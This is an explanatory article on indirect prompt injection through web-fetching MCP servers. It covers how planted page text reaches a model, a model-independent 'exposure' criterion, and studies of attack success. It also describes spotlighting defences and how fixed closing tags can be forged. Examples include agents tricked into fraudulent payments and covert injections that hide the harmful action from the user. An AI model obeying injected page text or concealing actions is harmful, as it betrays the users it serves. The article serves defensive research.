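# Marker tags, sanitisation and withholding: how servers that fetch web pages can limit prompt injection

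## How a fetched page reaches a language model

AI assistants often answer questions by looking things up on the web. The language model inside an assistant can only take in and produce text, so it cannot open a web page itself. A separate program, called a fetch server, retrieves pages or documents on request and passes their contents to the assistant's software, which adds them to what the model reads next.

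This arrangement has a security problem because almost anyone can get text onto a web page and phrase it as an instruction to the model. Sometimes the model follows it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Developers of fetch servers and assistants can mark text from strangers, clean it, or withhold the raw text. The effect of each measure depends on the route a page takes to the model.

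### Host, server and context

A language model's context is all the text it reads before producing its next output. In a chat assistant, the context usually holds the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far and anything the assistant has looked up. The model produces its output using only this context and what it learned in training.

The application that runs the model puts together the model's context. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside programs, this application is called the host. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* gives Claude Desktop and the code editor Visual Studio Code as examples. The outside programs are called servers, and each offers tools, which are functions the model can call, such as a weather lookup or a page download. The host connects to each server through a separate component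 called a client.

*No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divides an MCP interaction into three phases. First, the user registers a server with the host, which collects the names, descriptions and parameters of the server's tools. Later, during a task, the model picks a tool and the host sends the call. The server then carries out the call, often by reading data from elsewhere, and returns a tool result.

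According to *Tools* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol specification, a server can return a tool result as unstructured content, such as text or an image, or as structured content, which is data that the host can check against a published description. A weather server might return a sentence about the weather in New York, and it might also return a temperature field containing the number 22.5. The difference matters for security because a field that accepts only a number can't hold the arbitrary content that a passage of text can.

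When the result arrives, the host adds it to the conversation. The sample code in the Model Context Protocol overview does this in a single line. The standard does not prescribe how a host should manage its context, so a host may label the result, shorten it or withhold it.

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) specifies that the full conversation stays with the host and that a server cannot see into other servers. A fetch server therefore cannot determine whether the model reading its output can also send email. The host has that information, but it receives the page as finished text and cannot distinguish the site owner's sentences from a visitor's unless the server passes on more detail.

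### One request, from address to tool result

Suppose a user asks an assistant when a museum opens on Sunday. The museum's page lists the opening hours, followed by visitor comments, which anyone can write. A comment could be phrased as an instruction. The assistant has a fetch tool and perhaps others, such as one that sends email.

The steering group for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) maintains a small collection of reference servers, including Fetch, which retrieves web pages and passes them to a language model. The MCP repository describes these servers as educational examples that are not ready for production use, so it would be unfair to judge Fetch as a finished security product. It is useful here because it shows the basic path from web page to model with very little added.

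The model calls the tool with the address of the museum's page. Model Context Protocol's *Fetch MCP Server*, the server's official description, lists three optional settings besides the address: the maximum number of characters to return (5,000 by default), the starting character, and a switch for raw content. Before it downloads anything, the server checks the site's robots.txt file, in which site owners state what automated visitors may fetch. It also refuses addresses inside private networks. These steps limit which addresses the server may fetch but don't examine the page's text.

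The code of a public variant of the Model Context Protocol server, which differs from the original by omitting the robots.txt check, shows the remaining steps. The server downloads the page and passes the HTML, the markup language of web pages, to a library that extracts the main content, much as a browser's reader view does. A second library converts the result to Markdown, a light notation that uses ordinary punctuation for headings and links. The server then cuts the text to the permitted length and returns it as one text item, after a short line giving the page's address. If more of the page remains, the server adds an instruction to call the tool again, with the character to continue from.

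That last note is a legitimate instruction, and the server's designers expect the model to act on it. The model should therefore act on one sentence in the tool result because it came from the server, and ignore another because a museum visitor wrote it, even though both are in the same string of characters.

Whether the comments reach the model depends on the page. The extraction step exists to make pages easier to read, and on some sites it will drop the comment section along with the menus. Length also matters. If the converted page runs to 3,000 characters, the hours and the comments arrive together, but comments that begin at character 12,000 arrive only if the model keeps reading. Nobody designed these steps to separate the museum's words from the visitors'. The museum example assumes that the comments reach the model.

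The raw switch skips extraction and conversion, so the model receives the page's HTML source. This can be useful when the simplified version has lost something, such as a table. The source also includes material that a human visitor never sees, such as metadata and comments in the code. If the content is not HTML, the variant's code returns the raw text regardless of the setting and adds a line to indicate this.

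### Instructions and data in one stream

Once the host has added the tool result, the context contains the developer's instructions, the user's question and the museum page with its comments. Programmers met a similar problem long ago in databases. A program that builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed may execute the visitor's text, an attack called SQL injection after the language of the commands. The dependable remedy is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the command and the visitor's text separately and the database treats the text purely as data.

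*Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) drew this parallel and proposed the name "prompt injection". The day before, Riley Goodside had shown that GPT-3, an OpenAI model, would abandon a translation task when the text to be translated contained a contrary instruction. Willison, a software developer, wanted language models to adopt the database remedy and take instructions and data as separate parameters. One GPT-3 model already did this, but attacks placed in the data still worked. By April 2023 Willison had concluded that this remedy was extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to build on the existing architecture of language models.

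Separation at the interface does not last, because a model reads its input as a sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text. As Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, everything "eventually gets glued together" into that sequence. A host can label the parts, and developers train models to give a tool result less authority than a request from the user. Such training can help a great deal, but it produces a learned tendency that varies from model to model and from one wording to the next. With a parameterised query, by contrast, the database software enforces the boundary whatever the visitor types.

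### Indirect prompt injection

Goodside's demonstration was a direct prompt injection, in which the attacker typed into the application. Indirect prompt injection is text placed in a page, document or message so that a model reading it will treat it as an instruction. The attacker needs no access to the assistant, and the user who asked about opening hours may not notice the attack. Greshake and colleagues described indirect injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), where they classified the threats and demonstrated attacks on test applications and real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat.

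Such text is now on the public web, though it is rare. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion addresses in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of these attacks, then checked the matches, partly by hand. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. Site operators had written roughly four-fifths of the injections. Only 220, or 1.8%, came from comments and other user contributions, so the museum comment is an uncommon kind of injection. The true numbers are probably higher, because a search for known phrases misses injections with unfamiliar wording.

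Not all of this is malicious. Khodayari and colleagues, whose full collection also drew on two search engines for internet-connected machines, counted about 4,000 injections meant to protect a site's data and 3,000 meant to identify AI bots. Google also searched Common Crawl and found that many apparent injections were research papers and security articles about prompt injection. SecurityWeek reported that the genuine ones included harmless pranks, attempts to influence search rankings and some real attacks. A program that looks only for suspicious phrases would have trouble telling these apart.

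Some attackers are after money. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, July 2026) describes two campaigns found by the security company Zscaler. One used a page that posed as software documentation and was designed to make AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks through tools, pay for a bogus licence. The other used a site that imitated a cryptocurrency service. Zscaler ran its own agent against the pages with 26 different models, and four of them made the fraudulent payment. Two models judged the imitation site legitimate, but only when they had no trusted reference for the real one.

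### Measuring attacks and defences

Researchers commonly judge a defence by two measures. The attack success rate is the share of test attacks that achieve the attacker's aim. If testers plant 200 different comments on copies of the museum page, each written to make the assistant send an email, and the assistant sends it in 10 cases, the rate is 5%. Benign utility is the share of ordinary tasks the assistant completes correctly when there is no attack. To measure it, the testers would ask questions about the unaltered page, such as the museum's opening hours, and count the correct answers.

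Either number can mislead without the other. A fetch server that always returned an empty page would reduce the attack success rate of the museum comments to zero, but the assistant would never find the opening hours.

The attack success rate also depends heavily on the attack and the model tested. Zscaler's result, four models out of 26, is a count of models, not a success rate for any one of them. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing injections. Compliance reached 8% for smaller models when the page arrived as plain text, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the format preserved cues about the page's structure. Simplifying a page to make it easier to read may therefore also remove cues that help a model recognise an injected instruction. These low rates come from summarising pages, so they are a poor guide to what a determined attacker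 could achieve against an agent with an email tool. Because success rates vary in this way, Zhang and colleagues judge a server by whether an attacker's text can reach the context in a usable form, a property known here as exposure.

Gavish (2026), of Google's security team, writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection is not a problem that can be solved once and left. The three design options for fetch servers and hosts are meant to limit it. They all deal with outside text, which is any content in a tool result that someone other than the user, the host or the server may have written. On the museum page, this includes the opening hours as well as the comments, because the museum is also an outsider. A defence that discarded all outside text would therefore discard the answer to the user's question.

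Marker tags are character sequences placed around outside text to mark where that text came from. The comments still reach the model, but with a label. Sanitisation removes, escapes or rewrites parts of the outside text before the model reads it, so a comment may arrive altered or not at all. Withholding keeps the raw text from the model that chooses actions, which might receive only the Sunday opening and closing times.

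## Exposure as a property of the server, whatever model reads the page

Two assistants can use the same museum tool and receive exactly the same text from it. One might run a model that ignores the planted comment almost every time, while the other runs a model that obeys it in half the tests. If the tool were graded by attack success rate, it would get two different grades, even though the whole difference arises after it has sent the text.

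A fetch server is exposed if it has a tool that is vulnerable to indirect prompt injection. Zhang and colleagues call a tool vulnerable when attacker-controlled text can pass through it into the context and still work as an instruction there, whether or not any particular model obeys. Assistants that use the same server therefore share this part of the risk.

### What makes a tool vulnerable

The attacker in this account is a stranger with no access to the server, the host or the model. The server is not malicious, though its developers may have overlooked something. The attacker can only put text where the tool will later read it, for instance by publishing a web page, posting from an ordinary account on a platform such as GitHub, or altering a software package that the user later installs. Text saved locally, such as a file in a downloaded code repository, still counts as attacker-controlled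 if the attacker could have written it.

Running the model locally does not help either. *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI*, by the browser maker Brave, describes a test of Cotypist, a typing assistant with a local model. Instructions in a document on the user's computer led it to suggest inaccurate content and show the user's credentials in its suggestions. Brave concluded that a local model reading untrusted content is as "structurally exposed" as one in the cloud.

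Zhang and colleagues confirmed that a tool was vulnerable only if it met three conditions. The attacker must be able to write to the source, the tool must retrieve that source when called with realistic settings, and the attacker's text must appear in the tool result in a form that keeps its meaning as an instruction. The museum tool meets all three when the comments survive extraction. A general tool like Fetch is even easier to judge, because the attacker may have written the whole page it retrieves.

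### Two museum tools on four axes

A yes-or-no verdict omits a lot of detail, so the researchers also score each path on four axes. A high score always means more risk, so a high score for sanitisation means there is no sanitisation.

The museum tool could have two versions. The first returns the page as Markdown, including comments. The second reads the same page but returns only the Sunday opening time, in a field that accepts only a time of day. They score as follows on the axes.

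| Axis | What it measures | Tool that returns the page | Tool that returns only a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payload fidelity | How much of the attacker's text arrives intact | High: the comment keeps its wording | Low: the tool reduces the page to one value |
| Attacker controllability | How easily a stranger can write to the source | High: anyone can comment | High: anyone can comment |
| Semantic expressiveness | Whether the output can express an instruction | High: free text | Low: a time of day |
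| Sanitisation | Whether an explicit defence acts on the text | High: no defence | Low: the tool deliberately returns very little |

Attacker controllability is the same for both, since returning less doesn't stop people from commenting. It would fall to medium if the museum let only registered visitors comment, and to low if an attacker needed access to the user's computer.

Payload fidelity and semantic expressiveness both change in this example, but one can be high while the other is low. A tool that summarises the page returns free text, which could express an instruction, but the summary may have lost the attacker's instruction. A tool that copies a booking reference exactly has high fidelity, but its output has almost no room for an instruction.

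The sanitisation axis is the least clear-cut. Its middle level, partial sanitisation, includes cutting text to a maximum length, so Fetch's limit of 5,000 characters would lower the first museum tool's exposure from high to medium. That seems generous, because the limit removes comments only when they come late on the page, and the server's output then includes instructions for fetching the rest.

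The second tool's low scores depend on the field accepting only a time. If it accepted any string, a comment could end up in it. Even a strict field does not guarantee a correct answer, because a visitor who posts false opening hours might mislead the program that picks out the time. The user would then arrive at a closed museum, but the field could not carry an instruction for the assistant to send an email.

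### Twenty servers and 177 tools

Zhang and colleagues asked whether an analyst could find vulnerable tools from their published descriptions alone. Sometimes an analyst has nothing else to examine. Of 18,770 active servers in the official MCP registry, 3,007 ran at a remote address and had neither a downloadable package nor a link to source code.

Their program, MCPSEC, gives a language model the names, descriptions and parameters of a server's tools. The model predicts what each tool reads and returns, including steps missing from the description. Ordinary code assembles these predictions into possible paths from an outside source to the tool result and discards those that don't connect. The model then scores each remaining path on the four axes and, where it finds a vulnerability, writes a short attack scenario. The model is used only to analyse the server, so the result doesn't depend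 on whether it would obey injected text itself.

The researchers drew 20 servers at random from 86 popular open-source ones and sampled up to ten tools from each, 177 in all. The sample included web tools such as Firecrawl and Brave Search, browser controllers, and servers for GitHub, Slack and Notion. For 12 of the 20, the company behind the service maintained the server. Every server read at least one outside source, so the results do not measure how common vulnerable tools are across MCP as a whole. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) reports that 121 of 1,360 servers had at least one tool that takes in external content.

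MCPSEC flagged 143 of the 177 tools. To find out which tools were actually vulnerable, the researchers tested as many of the 177 as they safely could. They placed a harmless marker word in a source they controlled, such as a message or the body of a bug report, and checked whether the word came back in the tool result. If it did, they replaced the marker with a real injection inside their own running copy of the server. This kept the attack text off public services while still giving any filter in the server's code a chance to remove it.

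They confirmed 95 tools as vulnerable, of which MCPSEC had flagged 94. This is a minimum, because not all of the other 82 tools were shown to be safe. Some returned no external content, but others required a paid subscription, could not be tested without destructive or public effects, or gave inconclusive results.

The researchers also read the source code of the 143 tools that MCPSEC had flagged because they looked vulnerable. They found no sanitisation in 132 of them (92.3%), partial filtering in five and effective sanitisation in six. They did not review the source code of the other 34 tools, so the study gives no sanitisation rate for all 177.

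When the researchers ran the 143 tools with harmless inputs, 104 carried outside text into the tool result in a form that could hold an instruction. Sixteen passed it on word for word, and 88 restructured it first, for example by selecting or reformatting fields. Another 20 passed on only metadata, and 19 passed on no outside content.

More tools lacked sanitisation than delivered text an attacker could use, and the difference was mostly luck. When the researchers compared MCPSEC's attack scenarios with the code, 38 failed wholly or partly. In 24 of these, the tool reduced the outside content to data such as identifiers, counts or status codes, and in 22 it summarised or reformatted the content enough to spoil the attack. MCPSEC had named the wrong source in nine cases, and effective sanitisation accounted for only six. Some scenarios failed for more than one reason.

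A tool that returns only a status code is just as safe today whether its developer was thinking about attackers or saw no need to return more. But if the protection was accidental, another developer could unknowingly remove it by adding a description field to make the result more helpful.

Zhang and colleagues counted six tools with effective sanitisation, a category that covers both pattern-based filters and the deliberate minimisation of output. Minimisation is closer to withholding than to cleaning, so the figure does not mean that six developers had written successful filters. The researchers judged all six attack scenarios implausible after reading the code, which is encouraging but weaker evidence than testing the filters against attackers who adapt to them.

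Some of the paper's authors assigned all these labels using their own judgement. At least two of them assessed each tool, and they agreed on 83.3% of individual judgements before discussing their differences. That seems good enough to support the broad finding that explicit defences were rare, but not conclusions that depend on the difference between five tools and six.

### Following the text through the code

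When source code is available, a program can search it for the path directly. Hou, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Unsafe by Flow*, built a program that does this through static analysis, which examines code without executing it. Their running example is a fetch server.

The program first finds the function that handles each tool. It then marks any value that comes from outside, such as the body of a downloaded page, and follows the mark through the code. In the example, one step cuts the page's text to length, and the text then goes into the object the tool returns. The mark survives because the returned text still depends on the page. A tool that downloaded the same page but returned only a fixed message would have no path from the page to its output.

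This puts the definition of exposure into terms that a developer can check line by line. The path starts with outside content and ends with the tool result, so the developer doesn't need to choose a model to attack. Hou and colleagues do use a language model to interpret some ambiguous code, much as Zhang and colleagues use one to interpret descriptions.

The program also searches in the other direction, for paths from the arguments of a tool call to a dangerous operation on the server, such as running a system command. Across 15,452 server repositories, it found 549 groups of possible problems. Manual review confirmed 118 vulnerable paths in 87 servers.

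The study's count of 87 servers may understate how many were exposed. Of the 118 confirmed paths, 111 ended in code execution, five in a database query and two in a request that an attacker could direct to an address of their choosing. The count would not include a server that only returned a stranger's web page to a model, even though such a server had the kind of return path that the researchers define. The study is valuable here for its method, but it does not establish how many fetch servers were exposed.

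In one confirmed case, a server for searching public security reports downloaded each report from an outside service and passed the data to a function that runs text as program code. Whoever controlled that data could run commands on the server, with no language model involved that might refuse them. Programmers would call this server vulnerable even if nobody had attacked it, because outside text can reach something that will execute it. It is harder to say whether the same reasoning applies when the text reaches a model, which might decline to act on it.

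### Why leave the model out?

Zhang and colleagues argue that it does apply. Their reason is that the success of an attack depends on its wording and on the model, but every attack needs a path. With the unstated steps filled in, the argument has five premises:

1. An indirect prompt injection succeeds only if the attacker's text reaches the context in a usable form and the model then acts on it.
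2. How often models act on such text varies greatly with the model, the attack and the software around them.
3. The developer of a server usually has no control over these things and cannot see them.
4. The developer does control what the tool returns.
5. A security judgement about a server should rest on what its developer controls and on what stays true wherever people use it.

If all five hold, the thing to judge is whether usable attacker text can get through the server.

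The first premise is close to a definition, but it matters in practice because closing the path stops injections through that tool for every model. Finding that one model resists 200 test attacks doesn't show that another model will resist them, or that the same model will resist the next attack.

There is strong evidence for the second. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, most of them released in 2025. An attack usually counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

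People in the competition chose their own attacks, so part of that gap could reflect who attacked which model and how. The researchers therefore replayed a fixed collection of about 2,700 successful attacks against all the models. The attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 53% of the time against Qwen3 VL 235B. These rates are higher than in the competition because every attack in the collection had already worked on some model. The ranking also changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable model in the competition, had a rate of 45%, lower than Qwen3 VL 235B and one of Amazon's models. The rate for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, was only 16%.

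Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, found an even wider spread in July 2026. They ran 45 attack scenarios on 18 models, using 12 software frameworks for building hosts. Attack success rates ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. These results show how much an attack's success depends on the model that reads the text. They are not estimates for an honest fetch server, because the servers in these tests were malicious and mostly hid their instructions in tool descriptions.

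The surrounding software mattered less on average. Nine of the frameworks had overall attack success rates between 23% and 26%, but some models' rates differed widely between frameworks. Llama 4 Maverick's rate varied by 36.5 percentage points across those nine. Newer models were not always safer. For example, attacks succeeded 43.7% of the time against Mistral Large 3, about twice the rate for Mistral Large 2.

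The third premise follows from how MCP works, because the host keeps the conversation and chooses the model. The host's developer may not fully control the model either. Eight of the 18 model names that Shaikh and Montaruli used included no dated version, so the same name might later refer to an updated model that behaves differently.

The fourth premise holds for most tools. A developer can decide whether a tool returns a whole page or only a single time value, but some tasks require the whole page.

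The fifth premise is a view about responsibility, and not all software makers share it. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports of weaknesses to four organisations, which rejected them all. The maintainers of LangChain, a widely used framework, replied that their library "is not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". The MCP developers pointed to review by the host, while Microsoft and the company behind the Haystack framework said their software treats MCP servers as trusted.

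Some of these replies are reasonable for the cases they address. A framework can hardly inspect every sentence for hidden motives, and cleaning pages won't protect a user who installs a malicious server. But if developers of fetch servers also leave the model to handle outside text, they rely entirely on a defence whose measured failure rate ranges from under 1% to nearly 50%.

### When the model almost never obeys

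One objection is that a server can count as vulnerable under this criterion even when almost nothing goes wrong. Claude Fable 5 failed in only two of 465 scored trials, and injections are rare on the public web, appearing on fewer than ten pages per million. If a model obeyed 0.5% of them, an assistant reading pages at random would be hijacked less than once per 20 million pages, and many of the injections it encountered would be harmless anyway.

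Shaikh and Montaruli might seem to support this complaint, because looking only at exposure would ignore the largest effect in their study, the choice of model. They conclude that this choice dominates the security of an MCP application, and they advise organisations to treat it as a security decision.

But an attacker with a particular victim in mind can post in the victim's code repository, or send a document that the assistant will probably open, and then try again. Dziemian and colleagues found that successful attacks on each model increased roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. At a rate of 0.5%, a thousand attempts would produce about five successes. The competitors could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that real attackers often lack, so the researchers treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

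A low rate also reflects only the attacks already tried. Shaikh and Montaruli took their scenarios from published techniques, and they acknowledge that some models may have been trained on similar attacks. Such a model could do well on the test but worse against new attacks.

These replies justify keeping the model out of the judgement about the server, but not out of every judgement. The label "vulnerable" doesn't measure how likely an attack is or how much damage it would do. The museum tool passes the same comment to an assistant that can only answer questions and to one that can send email, but the second deserves far more concern. Anyone deciding whether to deploy an assistant needs to know about the server's exposure, the model's record and the other tools the assistant can use.

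The criterion "able to act as an instruction" is not fully independent of the model, because text can only be an instruction to some reader. This makes no difference for a time of day, which cannot instruct any model to send an email, or for a paragraph of plain English, which can instruct many models. File names, titles and text in unusual encodings fall in between. Zhang and colleagues treat the titles of proposed code changes and the biographies in user profiles as possible carriers. In the tests by Shaikh and Montaruli, one class of encoded instructions failed in all 209 trials, but a model outside the test might have read them.

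The most workable interpretation is that a form counts if some model, now or later, could plausibly take it as an instruction. This criterion does not depend on the model in use, though it still depends on a general idea of what models can read. It will also err towards caution in doubtful cases, which seems acceptable because the judgement need not change whenever a host updates its model.

### Does every useful page reader fail?

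If the user wants to know what visitors thought of the museum, a tool that returns only the opening time is useless. A tool that returns the comments is vulnerable by definition, however carefully its developer wrote it. Since every good page reader must fail this criterion, it might seem of little use to developers.

Some tools need to return free text, but others do so unnecessarily. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a Slack tool for updating a group of users. Someone can place an instruction in the group's description, and when another person later changes only the group's name, the tool may return the old description along with the new details. The researchers had no paid workspace in which to test this, but the source code supported it. The user needs to know only whether the name change worked, so they would lose nothing if the tool left the description out of the result.

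A similar check applies to any page reader. The museum tool could offer one function for opening hours and another for the text of the page. The second would remain exposed to prompt injection, but the assistant could look up Sunday's opening hours without reading the comments.

For tasks that do need the text, a verdict of "vulnerable" is best taken as information for the host. Zhang and colleagues judge each tool in isolation, without considering how the host assembles the context, so in effect they assume a host that passes the result straight to the model. A host could instead keep the page away from the model that can send email. The server would still be exposed by their criterion, but the application as a whole would have blocked the page's path to that model.

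Their recommendations follow roughly this order. Developers should first minimise output, so that a tool doesn't return a stranger's free text when the task needs only an identifier, a count or a status. When the text is necessary, the server should keep a record of where it came from and separate it structurally from anything the server wrote. Length limits and rule-based filters come next, but they offer only partial protection because a short or adapted attack may pass through them. The researchers also suggest additional safeguards around the model, so that no single measure has to catch everything.

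Fetch could separate its instruction to call the tool again from the page by putting them in different fields. The host could then distinguish the server's words from the page's, and a visitor's comment that imitated the instruction would arrive in the page field. The model could still read the comment, so the server would be no less exposed. How much the separation helped would depend on how the host and the model used it.

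## Marker tags around outside text

Even if Fetch returned its own note and the museum's page in separate fields, the host would still have to turn both into text for the model. Marker tags keep the separation visible in that text. The server or host puts one distinctive string before the page and another after it, and tells the model that everything between them came from outside.

### Boundary, instruction and model

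Marker tags work only if they set a boundary, an instruction explains it, and the model follows that instruction. Without the instruction, the two tags around the museum page are just extra punctuation. An instruction without a boundary warns the model about the page, but the model has to work out where the page ends. Even with both, the defence fails if the model obeys the comment.

No single developer controls the tags, the explanation of them and the model's response to them. The server is the best place to add the tags, because its code handles the page before adding any text of its own. If the host wrapped the whole tool result, the tags would also enclose Fetch's instruction to call the tool again, and a model that ignored every instruction inside them might never read past the first 5,000 characters. But the host controls the standing instructions, so a server can explain its tags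 only in a tool description or in the tool result, where the explanation has less authority. How reliably the model follows that explanation depends largely on the company that trained the model.

The tags separate the page from the user's request, but they don't mark which sentences on the page are the museum's and which are a visitor's, as a designer might want.

### Delimiting, datamarking and encoding

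In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024), Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft described three ways to mark outside text, which they collectively called spotlighting. Each method changes the outside text and adds a matching rule to the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions.

The simplest form is delimiting. The system prompt might explain that web pages appear between double angle brackets, and that the model must never follow instructions it finds there. The museum page would then reach the model like this:

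```
<<Open Sunday 10:00 to 17:00. Visitor comments: Lovely café, slow lifts.>>
```

Datamarking spreads the mark through the text. In the basic version, a program replaces every space with a chosen symbol, and the system prompt tells the model which symbol to expect:

```
Open^Sunday^10:00^to^17:00.^Visitor^comments:^Lovely^café,^slow^lifts.
```

On a long page, a comment may be thousands of characters away from the nearest delimiter. Datamarking puts marks throughout the comment itself, reminding the model at every word where the text came from. If the marks only replace spaces, a passage without spaces would have no marks, so Hines and colleagues recommend inserting the symbol at random points between tokens.

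Encoding converts the whole page into another notation, such as base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The opening hours and the comments become one seemingly unreadable block, which the model has to decode before it can answer the question. Hines and colleagues advise against simple letter-substitution ciphers, because an attacker who knew the cipher could control its output.

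### Fixed and random boundaries

Anyone who knows a closing tag can type it into a comment. The page might then appear to end halfway through the comment, and the rest would look like text from the host or the user. If a server's code is public and its tags never change, anyone can look them up. Hines and colleagues tell designers to assume that an attacker has seen their entire system prompt. They include delimiting mainly for comparison and recommend against using it in practice.

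A random boundary addresses this problem. For each request, a program generates a new tag, puts it around the page and updates the instruction to match. The visitor wrote the comment before the tag existed, so they could only guess it. If the tag has *k* characters, each drawn at random from a set of *N*, one guess has a 1 in *N*<sup>*k*</sup> chance of being right. Five characters drawn from the lower-case letters and digits give 36<sup>5</sup>, or about 60 million, possible tags, and each extra character multiplies that by 36. A tag that leaks later is of little use, because the next request will almost certainly have a different one.

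The same method works for the symbol used in datamarking. The fetch server fetch-guard puts random strings in its tags, and designers can choose random field names for structured data. Hines and colleagues also suggest starting with a mark that does not need to be secret. Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to characters, reserves some characters for private use. A program can delete one of these from every incoming page and then use it as the mark, so that no page already contains it.

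Random tags make the boundary around outside text harder to fake, but a comment inside it can still contain a persuasive request. A model also doesn't compare tags character by character, as a conventional program would, so a wrong tag that resembles the right one might still mislead it.

### The 2024 results

Hines and colleagues tested three OpenAI models: text-davinci-003 and the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. They generated 1,000 documents, each containing a variation on a simple attack that told the model to abandon its task and reply with a single keyword. They counted an attack as successful only if it took over the whole reply, so a model that summarised the document and mentioned the keyword in passing was counted as having resisted it.

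When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised unmarked documents, between 50% and 60% of the attacks succeeded. Adding a warning to the system prompt made almost no difference, but adding delimiters as well cut the rate by about half. Datamarking reduced the rate to 3.1%, and encoding reduced it to 0.0%. When the task was answering questions about a document, the rates were 8.0% with datamarking and 1.8% with encoding. GPT-4's rate on that task was 1.0% with datamarking.

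Hines and colleagues also checked whether marking made the models worse at ordinary work. GPT-3.5 Turbo did just as well with datamarked text on four standard tests of reading comprehension, yes-or-no questions, word meanings and the sentiment of film reviews. Encoding severely lowered its scores, and the model sometimes made decoding mistakes or invented content. GPT-4 handled encoded text well on most of the tests, so the researchers recommended encoding only for the most capable models and datamarking for the rest.

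The best result for encoding, 0.0%, came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model that had trouble reading encoded text. Some of the protection may have come from the model failing to decode the attack. A museum visitor using that assistant would be safe from the comment but might get the wrong opening hours, because the model could also misread the rest of the page.

Hines and colleagues found another simple defence that used no markers. They added a few worked examples to the system prompt of how to respond to a document that contains an instruction, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's attack success rate fell below 5%. They were wary of this result because the examples, like the test attacks, reflected tactics researchers already knew. The same caution applies to the figures for spotlighting, because the attack was simple, the models had no tools to misuse, and nobody rewrote an attack after it failed.

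### Delimiters in 2026

Results from newer tests are much less consistent. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) obtained the most favourable result with *INFUSE*, a benchmark in which agents carry out software tasks by running commands inside an isolated environment. They wrapped everything the agent read in labelled tags, such as a pair marking the start and end of a file. The attack success rate fell for all five models, and the average fell by 32.5 percentage points, from 58.2% to about 26%.

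The starting rate was high because the researchers had picked tasks on which attacks often succeeded. Across the full benchmark of 19 models, the average rate without defences was 19.6%, so most applications could not expect a reduction of 32 points. The runs with and without delimiters also covered partly different tasks, which makes the size of the effect less certain.

Nguyen and colleagues describe the change as purely structural, but their wrapper also ended with a reminder not to follow instructions from untrusted data, which may account for much of the wrapper's effect. Another defence in the same tests put brackets around the user's task instead of the outside text, told the model to follow only the text in the brackets, and repeated that rule after everything the agent read. The average rate with that defence was 14.3%, well below the rate with delimiters.

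The effect of delimiters on the user's task also varied by model. Gemma 3 12B's task completion score fell by 18.3 points, and GPT-4o mini's fell by 3.6.

Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) found almost no benefit from delimiters when they compared existing defences with *RAISED*, their own method of training models to resist injections. One of their benchmarks was AgentDojo, in which an agent uses simulated tools for office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, and some tool results contain injections. The system prompt stated the rule, and a fixed pair of tags enclosed each tool result. On AgentDojo, Gemma 4 12B became slightly more vulnerable and its benign utility fell from 84.5% to 80.4%, while Nemotron 3 Nano's attack success rate hardly changed. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended tasks, neither model's attack success rate changed by more than 1.2 points.

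*Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) studied covert injections, which succeed without leaving a trace in the agent's final answer. It also used AgentDojo, with 949 pairs of user and attacker tasks, and tested up to five styles of attack on each of four models, giving 19 comparisons between fixed delimiters and no defence. Attack success fell in seven comparisons, rose in nine and stayed the same in three. The most consistent falls, of about five points each, came with an attack that imitates the formatting of a conversation. This makes sense because a clear boundary should help most against attacks that work by blurring it.

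The first two rows of the table are AgentDojo results from Dhouib and colleagues, and the other four are AgentDojo results from Lee and colleagues for the most successful style of attack they tried. Because the attacks differ, each row is best read on its own.

| Model | Attack success without markers | Attack success with fixed delimiters |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 39.5% | 43.9% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 11.7% | 11.4% |
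| Qwen3 235B | 55.4% | 56.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5% | 37.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 38.5% | 36.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.8% | 47.8% |

With samples of this size, a difference of a point or two could easily be due to chance. The increases of four or five points for Gemma and Llama are less likely to be chance, but their cause is unclear.

Other tests from 2026 mostly fall between these results and those of Nguyen and colleagues. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) reports that delimiters helped somewhat on all three models tested. Against the most effective attack, the success rates fell from 26% to 23%, from 22% to 13% and from 30% to 25%. Benign utility rose on two of the models and fell on the third. In *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), spotlighting lowered the attack success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 11.1% to 8.1% but barely changed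 the rate against Kimi K2.5, which went from 17.4% to 17.5%. The models also completed more of their ordinary tasks with spotlighting than without, so marking doesn't always reduce utility.

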